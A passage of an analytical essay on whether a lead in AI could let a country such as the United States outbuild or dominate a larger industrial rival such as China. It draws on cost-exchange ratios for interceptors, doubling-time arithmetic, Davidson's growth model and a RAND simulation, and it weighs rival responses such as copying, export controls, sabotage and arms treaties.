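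Young rocket companies aren't a good guide to the cost of mass-produced interceptors. Research takes up a large share of their spending because they are still developing products and sell few of them. Once an interceptor is in production, building another requires hardly any new research. The cost of each additional interceptor is what matters in an arms race, and it consists mostly of materials, parts and factory work.

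Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in space, but satellites in low orbit move constantly, so most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile took off. If only one in 20 were within reach, the leader would need 20 interceptors in orbit to get one shot at each missile launched from the same area at the same time. At $100,000 each, those 20 would cost $2 million, twice as much as the missile, before counting the cost of putting them in orbit.

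The argument works better for slow drones, and doesn't require a lead in AI. A $4 million Patriot missile costs about 114 times as much as the $35,000 Shahed it shoots down. An American Merops interceptor drone costs about $15,000, less than half the price of the Shahed. Engineers achieved most of this saving by choosing a simple design. Scharre notes that some recent estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000, which would give the attacker the cost advantage again.

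A lower price wouldn't produce large numbers of interceptors by itself. Lockheed Martin could make about 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year when it signed its agreement with the Pentagon, and halving their price wouldn't have let the factory make more. For cheaper interceptors to offset a rival's larger industrial base, the rival's costs would also have to stay high for years. If China could copy the cost-saving methods within eight months, its missiles would become cheaper too, and the cost-exchange ratio might end up close to its starting point.

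### The head start needed to match a larger industry

A software lead could instead help a country automate its industry first. Suppose the rival's industry is R times as large, each industry doubles every T years once it is automated, and the leader begins D years earlier. If the leader's industry starts at size 1, then after t years it has grown to 2^(t/T). The rival's has grown to R × 2^((t − D)/T). The two are equal when:

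D = T × log2(R)

Here log2(R) is the number of doublings in an R-fold increase. The table gives the head start in years.

| Rival's size (R) | Both double every year | Both double every two years | Both double every year, but the leader takes a year longer to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 232 | 7.9 | 15.7 | 8.9 |

The last row uses the US Navy's estimate for shipyards, which mostly reflects commercial shipbuilding and is a poor guide to industry as a whole. The American and Chinese economies have about the same total output, and by value China's factories produce somewhat less than twice as much as America's. A ratio of two is therefore more reasonable for manufacturing, and three is close to the ratio of new Chinese warships to new American ones. An automated American economy could also move robots and steel into shipbuilding instead of waiting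 for its existing yards to double eight times.

On these figures, a fairly short head start could be enough. Binder argues that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. That would more than match a rival three times as large, even if the leader's weapons were no better. Binder adds that an automated country would need no workers to build its arsenal and fewer soldiers to use it, so a small population would no longer be much of a handicap.

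However, growth starts more slowly in Binder's account of the transition, where electricity output doubles in about four years and again in the next two. After six years, the leader would have four times its original electricity output, and a rival two years behind would have twice its own. The head start would therefore double the leader's size relative to the rival instead of quadrupling it.

If both industries doubled every year, a lead of eight months would offset a rival only up to 2^(8/12), or about 1.6, times as large. To offset China's larger industrial base, the United States would need a longer lead than it seems to have now, or would have to turn AI into working factories faster than China does.

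Start-up delays can easily use up the lead. A country that gets the right AI still has to build the first robots and automated plants. If both sides take equally long, the delays cancel out and the formula stays the same. If the leader takes S years longer, it needs an AI lead of:

T × log2(R) + S

The rival may be quicker because it can skip the leader's mistakes, or because it already makes the parts.

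A rival whose industry doubles faster can recover even after it falls behind. Suppose China's industry is initially twice as large as America's and begins growing three years later, but then doubles every 12 months while America's doubles every 18. The United States would catch up after a year and a half and be twice as large as China after three years, but China would draw level again after six. The United States would therefore have the larger industry for four and a half years, and could lose that lead without ever falling behind in AI.

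### Could China lose the AI race and still win the industrial one?

In their podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. China already has some of what shortens the start-up period, such as fast factory construction and most of the world's magnet production.

An authoritarian government could also force its people to consume less. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, but only every 20 months if it reinvested half of what it made. This difference could matter more than an eight-month lead in AI. Democracies have cut consumption in wartime, as the United States did when it stopped making cars, but they would find it much harder to do so through years of peacetime competition.

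The main counterargument is that better AI should also shorten the AI leader's doubling time, for example by designing robots that are easier to build. Nobody knows whether that would outweigh China's advantages. Forethought has released an episode on whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

So far the doubling time has been constant. Davidson argues that growth might instead accelerate, so that an early lead keeps widening. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out his case using this formula for an economy's output after t years:

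Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. An economy that follows this formula grows faster as it gets bigger. If one country starts with an output of 60 and another with 40, the first will have reached 600 by the time the second reaches 100. A lead of 1.5 to 1 has become six to one. (The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit.)

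Trade weakens this argument considerably. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy, so the leader, alone or with allies, would need more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise the US share alone above half, and notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

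Davidson finds the most convincing objection to his argument to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Followers can train their models on the leader's answers, hire spies, or take apart one of the leader's robots. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI system might then help a German factory build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it from pulling ahead.

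He and MacAskill also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage. World output has recently taken about 30 years to double, so they presumably assume that each doubling brings roughly as much new technology as 30 years of ordinary growth. That may not hold for an economy that doubles by building more copies of the same factories, as in Binder's model.

### Decisive economic advantage

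The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) uses a simulation to study when a temporary lead becomes permanent. The simulation tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have. Wider use can improve the AI, and the income from it can pay for more hardware. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when this feedback widens the gap faster than the follower can close it by copying and investing.

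Tobias Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. Each run covered 20 years and began with the leader holding a temporary advantage for between three months and two years. The two sides converged in about a fifth of the runs. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded.

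These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend mostly on something the simulation sets by assumption and doesn't test: whether a lead in AI quality widens by itself, as it might if AI systems improved their successors. Sytsma drew the setting that controls this evenly from a range in which more than 60% of the values make the lead widen by itself. By a rough calculation, a 100-fold gap appeared in nearly 80% of the runs with those values and in only about 5% of the rest.

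The simulation also doesn't cover a leader that begins with the smaller industrial base, because the leader's initial hardware advantage ranges from zero to large. Sytsma finds that scarce hardware can protect a leader, because the leader uses its higher income to buy more of it. If the follower owned most of the factories, the same feedback might protect the follower. He doesn't claim that economic dominance would produce military dominance.

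### What could the rival do during the build-up?

All of these calculations assume that the rival carries on as before. A government that expected to fall behind would probably try to copy the leader's technology first. Hardware can be copied too, as the United States did when it developed its LUCAS drone by reverse-engineering an Iranian one. A stolen weapon design could be worth more to a rival with more factories than to the leader that paid for the AI, because the rival might field more of the weapons.

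Each side can also cut off supplies the other needs. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, although China continues to make progress with older machines. China could stop exporting magnets and rare earths. A shortage that delayed the first American robot factories by three years would more than cancel the two-year head start in Binder's example, if China's own plans stayed on schedule.

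Sytsma tested how well a follower could defend itself by restricting the leader's chips, supplies and investment. In his simulations, the follower acted once the leader had five times its income. Moderately strong restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases where AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6% of cases where it was. Acting earlier worked better, so waiting for proof of a permanent lead would be risky for the follower.

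In the example of a rival twice as large, the rival is relatively strongest on the first day, before the leader's new factories have produced anything. That gives the rival a reason to consider sabotage or even an attack. Pimpale lists sabotaging the leader's training runs, corrupting its data and disrupting its supply chain as possible responses. He thinks direct attacks on data centres would probably start a war. Sabotage would come too late once the leader had trained its most capable systems, although the leader would still need factories and power stations, which are hard to hide.

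Nuclear weapons make attacking either side very dangerous, so they limit what the leader could do with a larger conventional force. A country that fears for its nuclear deterrent could build more silos and submarines, or prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. Pimpale warns that governments might do this because they expect a working defence, long before anyone has built one.

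The two sides could instead agree to limit interceptors, satellites or computing power for military research. Pimpale doubts that the side that is ahead would sign, since arms treaties have worked when both sides gave something up. But if its new factories were still years from completion, that side might have more to lose from sabotage or war than from a treaty.
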